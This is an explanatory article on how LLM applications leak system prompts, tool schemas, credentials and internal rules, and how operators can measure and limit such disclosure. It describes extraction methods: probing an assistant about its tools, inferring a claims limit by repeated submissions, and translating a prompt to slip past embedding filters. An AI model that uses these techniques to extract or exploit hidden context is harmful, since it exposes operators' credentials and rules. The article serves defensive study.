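# When an AI system's answers reveal too much: hidden instructions, system details and unsafe content

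## What an LLM application keeps hidden and how its answers reveal it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Most people use one through an application, such as a customer-service chat window or a coding assistant. The company that runs the application, called the operator, usually puts its own instructions before the user's question. It often also adds descriptions of functions that the model can call, passages from the company's files and the results of earlier function calls. Users normally see only their own messages and the model's answers.

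Engineers call the operator's instructions the system prompt. It is part of the hidden context, which is everything the model receives that the operator does not intend the user to see. An answer can reveal some of this material, for example by printing a paragraph of the instructions, naming an internal function, or mentioning a rule in passing. Disclosure means that an answer gives its recipient protected information. People who build and study these systems disagree about which information deserves protection, and about how much of it an answer must convey to count as disclosure. The disagreement affects the many operators who want an output control, because someone has to decide what the control looks for. An output control is a check outside the model that inspects each answer before delivery and passes, edits, replaces or blocks it.

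A model also learns things in training that an operator may want to withhold because they could enable harm, such as how to make a weapon. This unsafe content is separate from the hidden context, but the application's answers can reveal both.

### One sequence of tokens

Models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks that software represents as numbers. A developer's code may store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant) and some text. Software converts this list into a single sequence of tokens for the model, adding control tokens to mark where each message begins and which role it belongs to. Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, writes in its guide *Chat templates*, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens".

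OpenAI (2025) published the exact format for its gpt-oss models, with a worked example about the weather. The sequence grows in this order:

1. A system message gives the model's identity, the date its training data ends, the current date and the amount of reasoning it should do.
2. A developer message holds the operator's instructions (in the example, to use a friendly tone) and the definitions of three functions, two of which fetch the weather. OpenAI notes that this message is what people usually mean by "system prompt".
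3. The user asks about the weather in San Francisco.
4. The model writes a working note that it needs the weather function, and then a call to that function.
5. The application runs the function and appends the result: sunny, 20 degrees.
6. The application adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

The user reads only what comes after step 6. The model computes it from everything in steps 1 to 5.

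When a developer supplies tools, Anthropic's interface similarly builds one system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool configuration and the operator's own prompt, according to Anthropic's *Define tools*. Each definition contains a name, a plain-text description and a schema that lists the arguments. An operator who thinks of the system prompt as one paragraph about tone may therefore be sending several pages without realizing it. Anthropic also advises developers to write very detailed descriptions, with at least three or four sentences per tool, covering when to use it, when not to, and what it leaves out. It suggests including the name of the underlying service in the tool's name as well. This advice is good for performance, but following it also makes the definitions more informative to an outsider who obtains them.

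Many applications search the company's files for passages relevant to the question and add the best matches to the context, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) lists system instructions, conversation history, user messages, retrieved content and tool outputs as the usual parts of the context.

The model can repeat or describe any part of this text because it produces each new token from all the tokens before it, including hidden ones. The control tokens show who supplied each piece of text, and training teaches the model whose instructions to follow when they conflict. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's order of priority is system, developer, user, assistant, tool. This ranking doesn't restrict what the model can read, and the sequence has no equivalent of an operating system refusing a program access to a file.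 Blocking access completely would defeat the purpose of including the text, since the model has to read a tool's name to call the tool and read a rule to apply it.

An operator can add an instruction to keep the rest of the prompt secret, but that instruction is more text in the same sequence, and the model will usually, but not always, follow it. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found defensive instructions in about half of the deployed applications that leaked their prompts. Such instructions therefore can't be relied on to prevent leaks, though measuring how much they help would require a comparison with applications that did not leak.

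A model can reveal its instructions without quoting them. It can summarise them as it would a contract, translate them, or answer questions about them. Verbatim leakage reproduces protected text word for word, while semantic leakage conveys its meaning in other words. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* counts both, whether the text is reconstructed from one exchange or several. The paper also distinguishes three aims that are often confused. Prompt injection is an attempt to override the application's instructions, jailbreaking is an attempt to get past safety restrictions, and system-prompt extraction is an attempt to obtain the hidden text. Either of the first two can help with extraction, but success at one does not imply success at another.

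An LLM application can reveal hidden content without being attacked. The gpt-oss models write their reasoning, tool calls and final answers into separately labelled channels, and OpenAI warns developers not to show users the reasoning, which may contain harmful content. An application that mixes up the labels shows reasoning or tool calls to all its users.

### What an answer can carry

System information means facts about how an operator has built, configured or guarded an application, whether or not those facts stand in the hidden context. Several kinds appear in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. MITRE is a US non-profit organisation that does research for the federal government. The main kinds, with an example of each:

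- Instructions: a bank's chatbot explains how its prompt tells it to handle privileged account actions, a case that *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) uses to illustrate the problem.
- Filtering rules: an answer describes what the application treats as a sign of attack. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* turned up proprietary defence rules of this sort in a few leaked prompts.
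- Tool names and arguments: an answer shows that the assistant has a function for sending email and what that function takes as input.
- Document metadata: an answer gives the title, author or date of an internal file.
- Safety labels: an answer includes the score that a classifier gave the user's message, such as a fraud rating of 0.83.
- Credentials (keys, passwords or tokens that give access to a service): a popular travel-planning application kept its key for the Amap mapping service in its system prompt, so anyone who obtained the prompt could use the service on the developer's account.
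- Software versions: an answer names the release of the model or of a library behind the application.
- Error text: an answer repeats a database error, complete with table and column names.

The less obvious entries on this list can matter too. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in LLM agents, points out that retrieval scores, the numbers that rank files by how well they match a query, reveal which documents exist even if no passage from them appears. MITRE notes that class scores can help an adversary find a model's weaknesses, though the system often doesn't need to include them in its output. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Family* explains that even knowing the model family lets an attacker tailor the attack. The same entry says that an attacker may be able to infer the family from the way a model responds.

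Developers now deliberately put error text into the model's context. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting models to tools. One of its accepted proposals, *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, covers tool calls with invalid arguments. The error message goes back into the model's context so that the model can correct the call and try again without human help. This should raise the share of tasks that the model completes, but the model could also repeat to a customer text that a programmer wrote for a machine.

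With small exceptions, a filter for personal data lets all eight kinds through, because it looks for information that identifies people, such as names, addresses, telephone numbers, bank accounts and card numbers. Filtering rules, tool names, version numbers and keys don't identify anyone. The filter may remove a person's name from a document's author field but let the title through. A vendor may also include a detector for keys and passwords, but this is really a second filter, which recognises the format of a secret.

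Adding the missing categories would not fully fix the mismatch. Card numbers look the same in every application, but system information has no common form because it is sensitive only where an operator has a reason to protect it. One insurer may print its claims threshold in a brochure while another keeps it from customers, and the sentence stating it could be identical in both cases. A filter that checks only the answer cannot determine whether the threshold is confidential.

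### The older rule about error messages

Conventional software has had a smaller form of this problem for decades. When a program fails, its error message has to give the user enough information to fix the mistake without showing an attacker how the program works.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a rule for this. It is control SI-11, "Error Handling", in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, also known as SP 800-53. Error messages must "provide information necessary for corrective actions without revealing information that could be exploited". The organisation must also choose which people or roles get to see them. NIST gives four examples of exploitable information:

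- stack traces (a program's record of which functions it was running when it failed) and implementation details;
- failed logins in which someone typed a password into the username field;
- business information that a reader could derive from the message, even if the message does not state it;
- personal data, such as social security and credit card numbers.

A personal-data filter looks for only the last of these. The third goes further than much of the later writing on LLMs because it covers what a reader can infer.

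The catalogue dates from 2020, and NIST's August 2025 update left SI-11 unchanged. A neighbouring control, SI-15, is in effect an early output control that has organisations check a program's output against the content they expect. This is easy when the program returns a date or an account balance, but much harder when it writes free prose, because "expected" is harder to define. NIST is still developing guidance that would adapt the catalogue to AI, the *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, with LLM assistants among the proposed use cases. The project took that name in October 2026, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.

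MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration lists mistakes that make software and hardware vulnerable. One entry, *CWE-209*, covers error messages that include sensitive information about a program's environment, its users or associated data. This information may be valuable in itself, as a password is, or it may help with a further attack. For instance, if an attempt to tamper with a database query fails, the error message might display the broken query, which shows the attacker how the program builds its queries.

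MITRE advises that an error message should contain only what is useful to its intended audience "and no one else". It should not reveal how the program determined the error. Developers should also avoid inconsistent messages, such as a login page's different responses to a wrong password and an unknown username. Even though neither response contains a secret, an attacker can compare them to learn which accounts exist.

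System prompt leakage is one of the risk categories that the security foundation OWASP uses for LLM applications. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* matches it to CWE-200, the general weakness of exposing sensitive information, which includes CWE-209 as a special case. The paper adds that a leaked prompt can reveal more than a leaked configuration file, because the prompt may contain the application's strategies for enforcing its safety rules.

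A programmer can write an error message once, review it and keep it, but an LLM composes each answer afresh, so nobody can approve the wording in advance. MITRE recognises a weaker version of this problem, in which a language interpreter or another outside component generates the message and the programmer has no direct control over it. It recommends handling the error internally and showing the user a safe default. An LLM application can do that when a database call fails, but it would not be useful if it replaced every answer with a default.

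### MITRE's technique for discovering system information

ATLAS describes attacks by what the attacker is trying to achieve. In the entry "Discover LLM System Information" (AML.T0069, added in March 2025), the attacker wants the full system prompt, special characters that have a meaning for the model, or keywords that indicate what the model can do. The attacker may find these in a configuration file or extract them by interacting with the model. An output control can only help against extraction through the model.

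MITRE divides the technique into three parts. "Special Character Sets" covers discovering delimiters, such as the marks an application puts between retrieved text and the user's text. "System Instruction Keywords" covers names of functions and objects, which an attacker may later use to confuse the model or trigger calls to its plugins. "System Prompt" covers the instructions themselves, which the attacker uses to learn what the system can do and how to get around its guardrails.

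In all three, the information is useful for a later attack. MITRE's separate entry "Extract LLM System Prompt" treats the prompt as worth stealing in itself, because it may be part of a provider's competitive advantage and count as intellectual property. A third entry, "Discover AI Agent Configuration", covers agents, which are LLM systems that act through tools. Attackers may also want to know which data sources an agent can reach and which events trigger it. They may be able to learn about an agent's tools simply by asking it.

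That last point shows why a catalogue of attacks cannot fully define disclosure. An ordinary customer may ask an assistant what it can do, and the same answer that helps the customer would be a leak if an adversary received it. ATLAS also records what attackers look for, not how much damage they do once they have it.

### A travel insurer's assistant

Suppose a travel insurer runs an assistant on its website for customers who want to make a claim. The assistant's system prompt has four parts. The first is a role description for the insurer's claims assistant. The second is a rule that claims up to 2,000 euros are approved automatically. The third defines a function, `pay_claim`, as a tool that takes a policy number, an amount and a bank account. The fourth is an API key, a credential for the insurer's payment service. A developer pasted the key into the prompt, as the developer of the travel-planning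 application did with the Amap key.

A customer whose luggage has gone missing writes in. The model might produce any of five answers.

| Answer | What the customer reads | What it carries from the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | "I'm the insurer's claims assistant. I can help you make a claim." | The role, in general terms |
| B | "Smaller claims, up to about two thousand euros, go through without anyone looking at them." | The approval rule, in other words |
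| C | "I use `pay_claim`, which needs a policy number, an amount and a bank account." | The tool's name and arguments |
| D | An explanation of a failed payment that includes the API key | The credential itself |
| E | "A claim for 1,900 euros would be approved at once." | No part of the text, but one consequence of the rule |

None of the five answers contains personal data, so a filter for personal data would let them all through. A filter that searched for long passages of the system prompt would probably miss B, which shares hardly any wording with the rule, and would certainly miss E.

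Answer E is the hard case because it is true, helpful to a customer with a 1,900-euro claim, and mentions no rule or threshold. The customer can still conclude from it that 1,900 euros falls within whatever limit exists, though that limit could be 2,000 euros or 5,000. Two of the categories in *Agents That Know Too Much* apply to cases like this: information that an agent never returns word for word but lets a reader infer, and answers that each stay within policy but together disclose something none of them does alone. SI-11 counts both for and against E, which gives the customer something useful but also gives an outsider a small piece of the rule.

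Which of the five count as disclosure depends on which of four views one takes. Under the narrowest, only credentials count, along with security controls that someone wrongly placed in the prompt. A stricter view counts any reconstruction of the hidden text, verbatim or paraphrased. The third instead counts whatever a recipient can work out about the system from its answers. The fourth is that users should be able to learn what the operator has told the system.

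## The view that only credentials and misplaced controls matter

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of its 2025 list of the ten most critical risks in LLM applications, is the fullest statement of the narrowest view. OWASP holds that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that nobody should use it as a security control. If someone extracts a prompt containing a database password, OWASP faults the developer for storing the password there. It likewise objects to prompts that tell the model which users may edit which records, because they leave authorization checks to a program that people can manipulate, and that weakness exists even if nobody ever reads the prompt.

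The argument is that operators need to protect the database itself, because stopping the leak still leaves it badly protected. Once the database is properly protected, they can tolerate the leak.

OWASP lists four kinds of exposure. The faults in the last column below follow from its argument, though OWASP does not state all of them.

| What the prompt exposes | OWASP's example | The underlying fault |
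|---|---|---|
| Sensitive functionality | API keys, or the type of database behind a tool, which helps an attacker choose a malicious query | The developer stored a key in the prompt, or the database accepts malicious queries |
| Internal rules | A bank's chatbot has limits of $5,000 a day on transactions and $10,000 on loans | The bank leaves the model to enforce the limits |
| Filtering criteria | An instruction to refuse requests for information about another user | The model can fetch other users' data, and only a sentence stops it from passing the data on |
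| Permissions and roles | A line stating that administrators can modify all user records | The application does not check roles itself |

In the bank example, OWASP writes that attackers who learn the limits can get past them. That follows only if the model enforces the limits. Payment software that rejects any transfer over the daily limit will do so whether or not the customer knows the limit.

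OWASP also describes such rules as confidential, which sits awkwardly beside its claim that the prompt is no secret. The two statements fit together only if confidential rules do not belong in the prompt at all. Its four remedies point that way:

1. Keep keys, database names, user roles and the permission structure in systems that the model does not access directly.
2. Avoid relying on the prompt for strict control of behaviour, because prompt injection can override it. A separate system should detect and block harmful content, for example.
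3. Put guardrails outside the model, including an independent check on whether its output meets expectations.
4. Enforce privileges and authorization in software that behaves predictably and that people can audit. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, split them among several agents and give each the least access it needs.

The independent check in the third remedy is an output control. OWASP recommends it partly because training a model not to reveal its prompt doesn't guarantee that it won't, which is an odd reason if revealing the prompt does no harm. The check makes more sense as protection against mistakes, such as a key that a developer forgot to remove from the prompt.

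Moving sensitive material out of the prompt is more dependable than guarding it there. Eric (2026), in *Hidden Context Exposure*, part of a Taiwanese series on LLM security, explains that a model has no access to text that the application never put into its request.

### What behaviour gives away

Secrecy would be hard to keep in any case. OWASP argues that attackers "will almost certainly be able to determine many of the guardrails" by using the application and observing the results. It gives no measurements, but the travel insurer from the previous section shows how this could work. Suppose an outsider guesses that the insurer automatically approves claims up to a limit, which is a multiple of 100 euros and no higher than 10,000. There are 100 possible limits. Submitting a claim for 5,000 euros and seeing whether it is approved at once rules out about half of them. By halving the remaining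 range each time, the outsider can find the limit in at most seven claims, without seeing the prompt.

Filing seven claims is much more trouble than asking the assistant, though. Each claim needs a policy and a plausible loss, and it leaves a record that the insurer's fraud team can read. The argument is therefore strongest for rules that show up in ordinary conversation, such as a ban on a topic, where each test takes one message. It is weaker for rules that take effect rarely or only when money moves. It does not work for credentials, since nobody can deduce a random key from an assistant's behavior, and that is a good reason to treat keys differently from the rest of the prompt.

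### Kerckhoffs's principle

The second supporting argument is much older than LLMs. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed as one requirement for military ciphers that a cipher must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret. An army can change a key quickly, but replacing a cipher means retraining everyone who uses it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the same idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), calling it "open design". They argued that protection should rest on keys and passwords, which are easier to guard than the workings of a mechanism that many people use.

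OWASP's 2025 entry does not cite Kerckhoffs, but its reasoning is close to his. The prompt corresponds to the cipher's design, because strangers interact with it constantly and rewriting it takes effort and testing. The API key corresponds to the cipher key, because the operator can store it elsewhere and replace it in minutes.

Kerckhoffs's principle applies less well to prompts than to ciphers, however. A good cipher stays secure after an enemy learns how it works because the key is still secret. An instruction to refuse certain requests has no key, so once an attacker has read it, the only protection left is the model's tendency to follow it, which is not reliable. Hiding the text may therefore be one of the few things that slow an attacker down. Kerckhoffs argued that armies should not depend on hiding their ciphers, not that they should publish them, so an operator can accept the principle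 and still keep a prompt private as an extra precaution.

### Hidden Context Exposure

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August, the first to check practitioners' votes against recorded incidents. It renamed System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure and moved it down one place, to eighth. According to SC Media, which covered the edition in partnership with OWASP, the entry now includes developer instructions, tool schemas and policy information as well as the system prompt.

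OWASP still advises assuming that outsiders can discover hidden context and "that any contents of the context should not be considered a secret", as quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Invicti, a security company, connects this with the general advice against security by obscurity, which means relying on defences that fail once an attacker understands them. In SC Media's summary, hidden context should not be the *sole* control for authorization or policy. That is slightly weaker than the 2025 position that the prompt should not be a security control at all.

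The larger change concerns leaks that contain no credential. In 2025 OWASP wrote that disclosure of the prompt itself "does not present the real risk". In the 2026 edition, as Invicti describes it, exposure amplifies other risks. An attacker who knows an application's rules can target prompt injection more precisely, and one who knows its tool schemas has more ways to misuse an agent's powers. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, an account of the new category by the training company SecureFlag, includes a case in which an attacker obtains only the names and parameters of an application's tools. The attacker gets no credential and does not openly bypass any policy, but now has concrete targets for the next attempt.

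Severity in the new entry ranges from informational to critical. According to SecureFlag, exposure is informational if the context contains no secrets and no logic that matters for security. It can become critical if the context holds credentials or if the application relies on secrecy for authorization. OWASP emphasised the same two faults in 2025, so the older view's concerns remain at the top of the new scale, which now also includes rules and tool definitions somewhere below them.

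### The insurer's five answers

The kinds of exposure in the 2025 entry include both answer B, which resembles the bank's transaction limit, and answer D, which prints the API key. But only D does harm by itself, because anyone who reads the key can use it. The insurer should revoke the key and store its replacement in the software that runs `pay_claim`, since the model doesn't need to see the key. The model would write a call containing a policy number, an amount and a bank account, and the software would add the key when it contacts the payment service.

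Answer C, which names the function and its arguments, matters only if `pay_claim` is badly built. A well-built version checks that the policy belongs to the logged-in customer, that the insurer has approved the amount and that the bank account is the one on file. An outsider gains little from knowing its arguments. If the function instead pays any amount to any account the model specifies, the insurer has a serious problem that hiding the function's name won't solve. Under the 2026 entry, C could count as a risk even with the well-built version, though probably not a severe one.

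Answer B reveals the rule that claims up to 2,000 euros are approved automatically. If the claims software applies the limit, it will hold a 2,500-euro claim for review even if the claimant knows the rule. If the limit exists only as a sentence in the prompt, someone can try to get the model to approve 5,000 euros whether or not they have seen answer B. Answer E reveals less, confirming only that a 1,900-euro claim would pass, and whether that matters also depends on where the limit is applied. Answer A contains only information the insurer would be willing to publish on its website.

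The limit is a harder case than this suggests, because knowing it can help a fraudster even when the software enforces it perfectly. Someone who has read answer B can invent a loss of 1,900 euros and avoid review by a human examiner. Following OWASP's reasoning, the insurer would change the control, perhaps by having staff examine a random sample of small claims, so that staying under the limit no longer guarantees payment without review. That is sound advice, but it takes staff time. An insurer could reasonably decide that keeping the number secret is cheaper, even knowing that a patient fraudster might find it.

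### Commercial value and cheaper attacks

Some operators want to protect a prompt for reasons other than application security. F5's *LLM07* compares obtaining a system prompt to obtaining the source code of a proprietary application, and MITRE also recognises that a prompt may be intellectual property. Publishing source code need not make software unsafe, since plenty of secure software is open source, but companies still guard code that took them years to write because a competitor could copy it. The 2025 entry deals with security and does not cover the loss from copying.

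Another objection is that leaks make attacks easier. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, describes attackers who ask an assistant what it can do, which tools it has and what it refuses, then use the answers to design an attack for that application. Akamai, the security company where Meiri leads research, has studied more than 170 real assistants. Meiri reports that an assistant may refuse a direct request for sensitive information but still reveal its tools and limits.

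Akamai plans to offer a detector for this kind of probing, and Meiri gives no figure for how much effort the knowledge saves an attacker. The observation also supports OWASP's view, because if harmless-looking questions can reveal an assistant's tools, hiding the prompt's exact wording conceals little.

The reply to both objections is to move anything valuable or dangerous out of the prompt. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* summarises the aim as a design in which disclosure has little security impact. When OWASP (2026) announced its new guidance in September, Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, similarly said that operators should assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and should put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do. With those controls in place, an attacker may still save time by reading the prompt but should gain much less from it.

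### What has to stay in the context

The insurer can move the key to the payment software and the limit to the claims software. The role description and the definition of `pay_claim` have to stay in the prompt, because the model needs both to do its work. If the insurer wants the assistant to tell customers about the limit, the prompt must include the limit too, but in that case the insurer has already decided to make it public.

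In most applications, the material that has to stay includes:

- the names, arguments and descriptions of the tools that the model calls;
- rules about the conversation itself, such as its tone, which subjects to decline and when to pass a customer to a member of staff;
- retrieved passages and tool results that the model needs for its answer.

Conventional software can compare a claim with a number, but it cannot easily judge whether a customer is asking for legal advice. A second model could make that judgement, though it would need the rule in its context. This might still help, because customers would not talk to that model directly.

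Operators can also reduce the information that remains. SecureFlag recommends giving the model only the tools and parameters that each task requires, and keeping authorization requirements and hints about roles out of the tool descriptions. OWASP's suggestion to use separate agents has a similar effect if the customer-facing agent never receives the definitions of the tools that move money. Anthropic's advice to write long, detailed descriptions only partly conflicts with SecureFlag's, since a description can explain when to use a tool without listing who has permission to use it.

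The reply is weakest when the prompt itself has commercial value. A prompt may be worth copying because its wording gets unusually good work out of the model, and that wording is useful only where the model can read it. An operator could remove the text by training the behaviour into the model, but competitors could still study the behaviour. A company whose product is largely a well-written prompt can move every key and limit out of the context and still have its most valuable asset there.

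## The view that any reconstruction of the hidden text is disclosure

People who consider the prompt itself valuable count any reconstruction of its protected text as disclosure, even a paraphrase that contains no keys and doesn't make attacks easier.

Jiang, Jin and He (2024) give the economic reason in *PromptKeeper*. Many companies build on the same widely available models, so a company's prompt may be a greater competitive advantage than the model that runs it. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* likens the prompt to the core logic of a conventional program and the model to a general-purpose engine that executes it. Every leaked prompt in that study contained enough of the task description and operating rules for an outsider to clone the application's functions. Cloning is also quick, because the outsider can paste the prompt into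 an account with the same model supplier instead of having to build and host a program, as someone who stole source code would.

Operators may also want to hide compliance instructions and safety rules. But the commercial value of the text varies a lot between applications. A writing assistant may be little more than its prompt, but a competitor who copied the travel insurer's prompt would still have no claims software, policies or customers.

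### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI system for medical professionals, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had tried to trick the system into revealing its full prompt. JD Supra, a legal publisher, quotes the complaint as calling the system prompt an "extremely valuable asset". OpenEvidence also accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to get access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025). In June, OpenEvidence filed similar suits against two other companies, Doximity and Veracity Health.

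Pathway replied that questioning a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. US trade secret law lets people work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, and it protects only information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, asks whether details a model freely provides can still qualify as trade secrets. An operator might therefore want an output control partly to show that it took reasonable steps, even if the control sometimes fails.

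None of the three lawsuits produced a final judgment on whether a system prompt can be a trade secret. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October 2025, after Doximity had bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It settled the second case, against Veracity Health, soon afterwards (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). The third case has also ended (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

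### What counts as a reconstruction

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* defines system-prompt leakage as "unauthorized reconstruction of protected system instructions from model outputs". The reconstruction may be verbatim, near-verbatim or equivalent in meaning. Suppose the insurer's approval rule has this wording in the prompt:

"Approve claims of 2,000 euros or less automatically."

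An answer that prints this sentence is verbatim leakage. If the answer changes the punctuation or swaps "less" for "under", the leakage is near-verbatim. A Greek translation is equivalent in meaning, and for practical purposes answer B is too: "Smaller claims, up to about two thousand euros, go through without anyone looking at them."

The definition also covers a reconstruction assembled from several answers. For example, the assistant might tell a customer that the insurer approves small claims automatically, up to a limit in whole thousands of euros. In two later answers, it might say that a claim for 1,900 euros would be approved automatically and that a claim for 2,500 euros would go to an examiner. The customer can then work out that the limit is 2,000 euros, although none of the answers states it.

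The words "unauthorized" and "protected" keep the definition from covering everything the assistant says about itself. The paper treats only the protected portions of a prompt as sensitive. The insurer is happy for customers to know that they are talking to a claims assistant, so answer A is not leakage even if it repeats the role description word for word. Someone at the insurer therefore has to mark which parts of the prompt are protected, which is easy for a key and harder for three pages of advice on calming an angry customer.

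### Measuring similarity

Researchers who study leakage usually know the prompt they are trying to extract, so they can compare it with the model's output. An operator can make the same comparison before sending an answer. Four kinds of measure are common.

Exact match is the strictest measure, counting a success only if the recovered text is identical to the prompt. Substring match is looser. It ignores small differences in formatting and accepts an output that contains the whole prompt with other text around it. Both take little compute and are easy to interpret, but they miss a lot. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), a study of privacy leakage in LLM agents, reports 12 outputs that conveyed useful protected information but that exact matching missed. One was a single code name from a longer protected set, which exact matching scored as zero because the rest of the set was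 missing.

**ROUGE-L** measures shared word sequences. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Dividing the length of this series by the length of the protected text gives the recall, R, and dividing it by the length of the answer gives the precision, P. *Mitigating Database Leakage in RAG Systems with Keyword-Grounded Fact Substitution* (2026) uses the standard formula for combining them:

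ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) · R · P / (R + β² · P)

The number β sets how much recall counts relative to precision, and with β = 1 they count equally. Scores run from 0 to 1.

**Cosine similarity** is meant to capture meaning. A separate model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If a and b are the two lists, the score is

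cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| · |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a as a vector. The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

In practice, unrelated texts rarely score near zero. Jiang and colleagues rescaled cosine similarity to run from −100 to 100 and attacked a Llama model that had no defence. Its answers scored 91.0 on average against the real prompts. When they ran the same attacks on the model without a system prompt, its answers still scored 73.2. An operator who saw a score of 73 might think that most of the prompt had leaked, when none of it could have. Embeddings can also fail across languages. One control in the same study used an embedding model trained mainly on English text, and it let through answers that revealed an English prompt in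 French.

**A judging model** compares the original prompt with an attacker's guess at it and scores the match. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* uses GPT-4.1, which checks whether the guess reproduces the original word for word and, if not, whether the meaning is consistent. It then writes a short explanation and gives a rating from 1 to 10. A capable judge can recognise a paraphrase or a translation, but nobody has defined what separates a 4 from a 5, and another judge may give a different rating.

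The measures can differ widely on the same outputs. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* tested a filter that removes leaked prompt text from answers. For one automated attack on the Qwen 2.5 model, the results were 0.11 for exact match, 0.29 for substring match, 0.61 for cosine similarity and 0.66 for ROUGE-L. Judged by exact match alone, the filter stopped about nine attacks in ten, but the other figures suggest that attackers often still got a substantial part of the prompt.

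### A leak that scores low and a harmless answer that scores high

The insurer's rule has eight words and answer B has fifteen. The longest sequence of words they share in the same order is "claims … euros", which has two words. Recall is therefore 2/8 and precision is 2/15, which gives a ROUGE-L score of 0.17 with β = 1. The score is low even though a customer who reads B knows the rule.

Now suppose another customer has paid a premium online and asks why the bank did not request confirmation, mentioning that the bank has its own 2,000-euro threshold. The assistant replies, "Your bank may approve payments of 2,000 euros or less automatically." This answer contains nothing about the insurer, but seven of its eleven words also appear in the rule, in the same order.

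| Measure | Answer B, which gives away the rule | The answer about the bank, which is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or substring match | No | No |
| Longest shared series | 2 words | 7 words |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.17 | 0.74 |

Any ROUGE-L threshold low enough to catch B also catches the answer about the bank. Embeddings would probably rate B higher than ROUGE-L does, but they might also rate the bank answer highly, since both are about approving sums of money without a check. A judging model has the best chance of separating the two because it can use the fact that one is about the insurer and the other about a bank.

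The length of the prompt causes a further problem. If the insurer compares each answer with its whole 800-word prompt, an answer that is just a verbatim copy of the rule has a ROUGE-L score of only 0.02. A judge that rates guesses at a complete prompt may also give it a low mark, correctly, because it leaves out almost everything. These measures suit researchers who want to know how much of a prompt an attack recovered. An operator who wants to protect one sentence should compare answers with that sentence.

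### PromptKeeper's test

A similarity score also can't show whether an answer came from the prompt. Many prompts contain generic advice, which an answer can resemble by coincidence. Jiang and colleagues designed PromptKeeper to avoid relying on similarity. They first posted it in December 2024 and published it in 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They start with answers that a model gives without a system prompt, which can't leak the prompt, and then check whether a new answer looks as if it could be one of them.

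Call the system prompt p, the user's query q and the answer r. Mutual information, written I(r; p), measures how much knowing either r or p tells you about the other. It is zero if the two are statistically independent and positive if they are not. The test chooses between two hypotheses:

- H₀: I(r; p) > 0, so the answer carries information about the prompt.
- H₁: I(r; p) = 0, so it carries none.

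A statistical test keeps H₀ unless there is enough evidence against it. PromptKeeper cautiously takes leakage as H₀, so an answer counts as a leak until the test clears it. Statisticians call it a false positive when a test rejects a true H₀. In PromptKeeper, a "false positive" is therefore a missed leak and a "false negative" is a false alarm, whereas many other security papers use the terms the opposite way. PromptKeeper's 5% false positive rate setting refers to the share of leaking answers that the test clears, not the share of harmless answers that it flags. The paper's footnote explaining "false positive" is inconsistent with this usage, because it calls a detected leak a "true positive".

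The next step is to compare how probable the answer is under each hypothesis:

Λ = f_other(r) / f_zero(r)

Here f_other describes answers that carry information about the prompt and f_zero describes answers that carry none. A high ratio points to leakage. The test clears an answer if Λ is below a cut-off c, and the operator sets c so that

Pr(Λ < c | H₀) = α

The tolerance α is the share of leaks that the operator is willing to miss. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no test that misses the same share of leaks clears more harmless answers than a test of this form.

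That guarantee requires knowing f_other and f_zero, and nobody can write them down, because the number of possible answers is astronomical. Jiang and colleagues therefore replace the whole answer with a single number, its mean log-likelihood. For an answer of n tokens, r₁ to rₙ, this is

M = (1/n) · [log Pr(r₁ given p, q) + log Pr(r₂ given p, q, r₁) + … + log Pr(rₙ given p, q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)]

(The paper divides by n − 1, which makes hardly any difference for an answer of ordinary length.) Each term is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. Logarithms of probabilities are negative or zero, so an M near zero means that the answer was very predictable. When a model copies its prompt, each word is easy to predict from the text before it, so M is high. An answer unrelated to the prompt usually has a lower M. The model already computes these probabilities as it writes,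 so the test adds almost no work.

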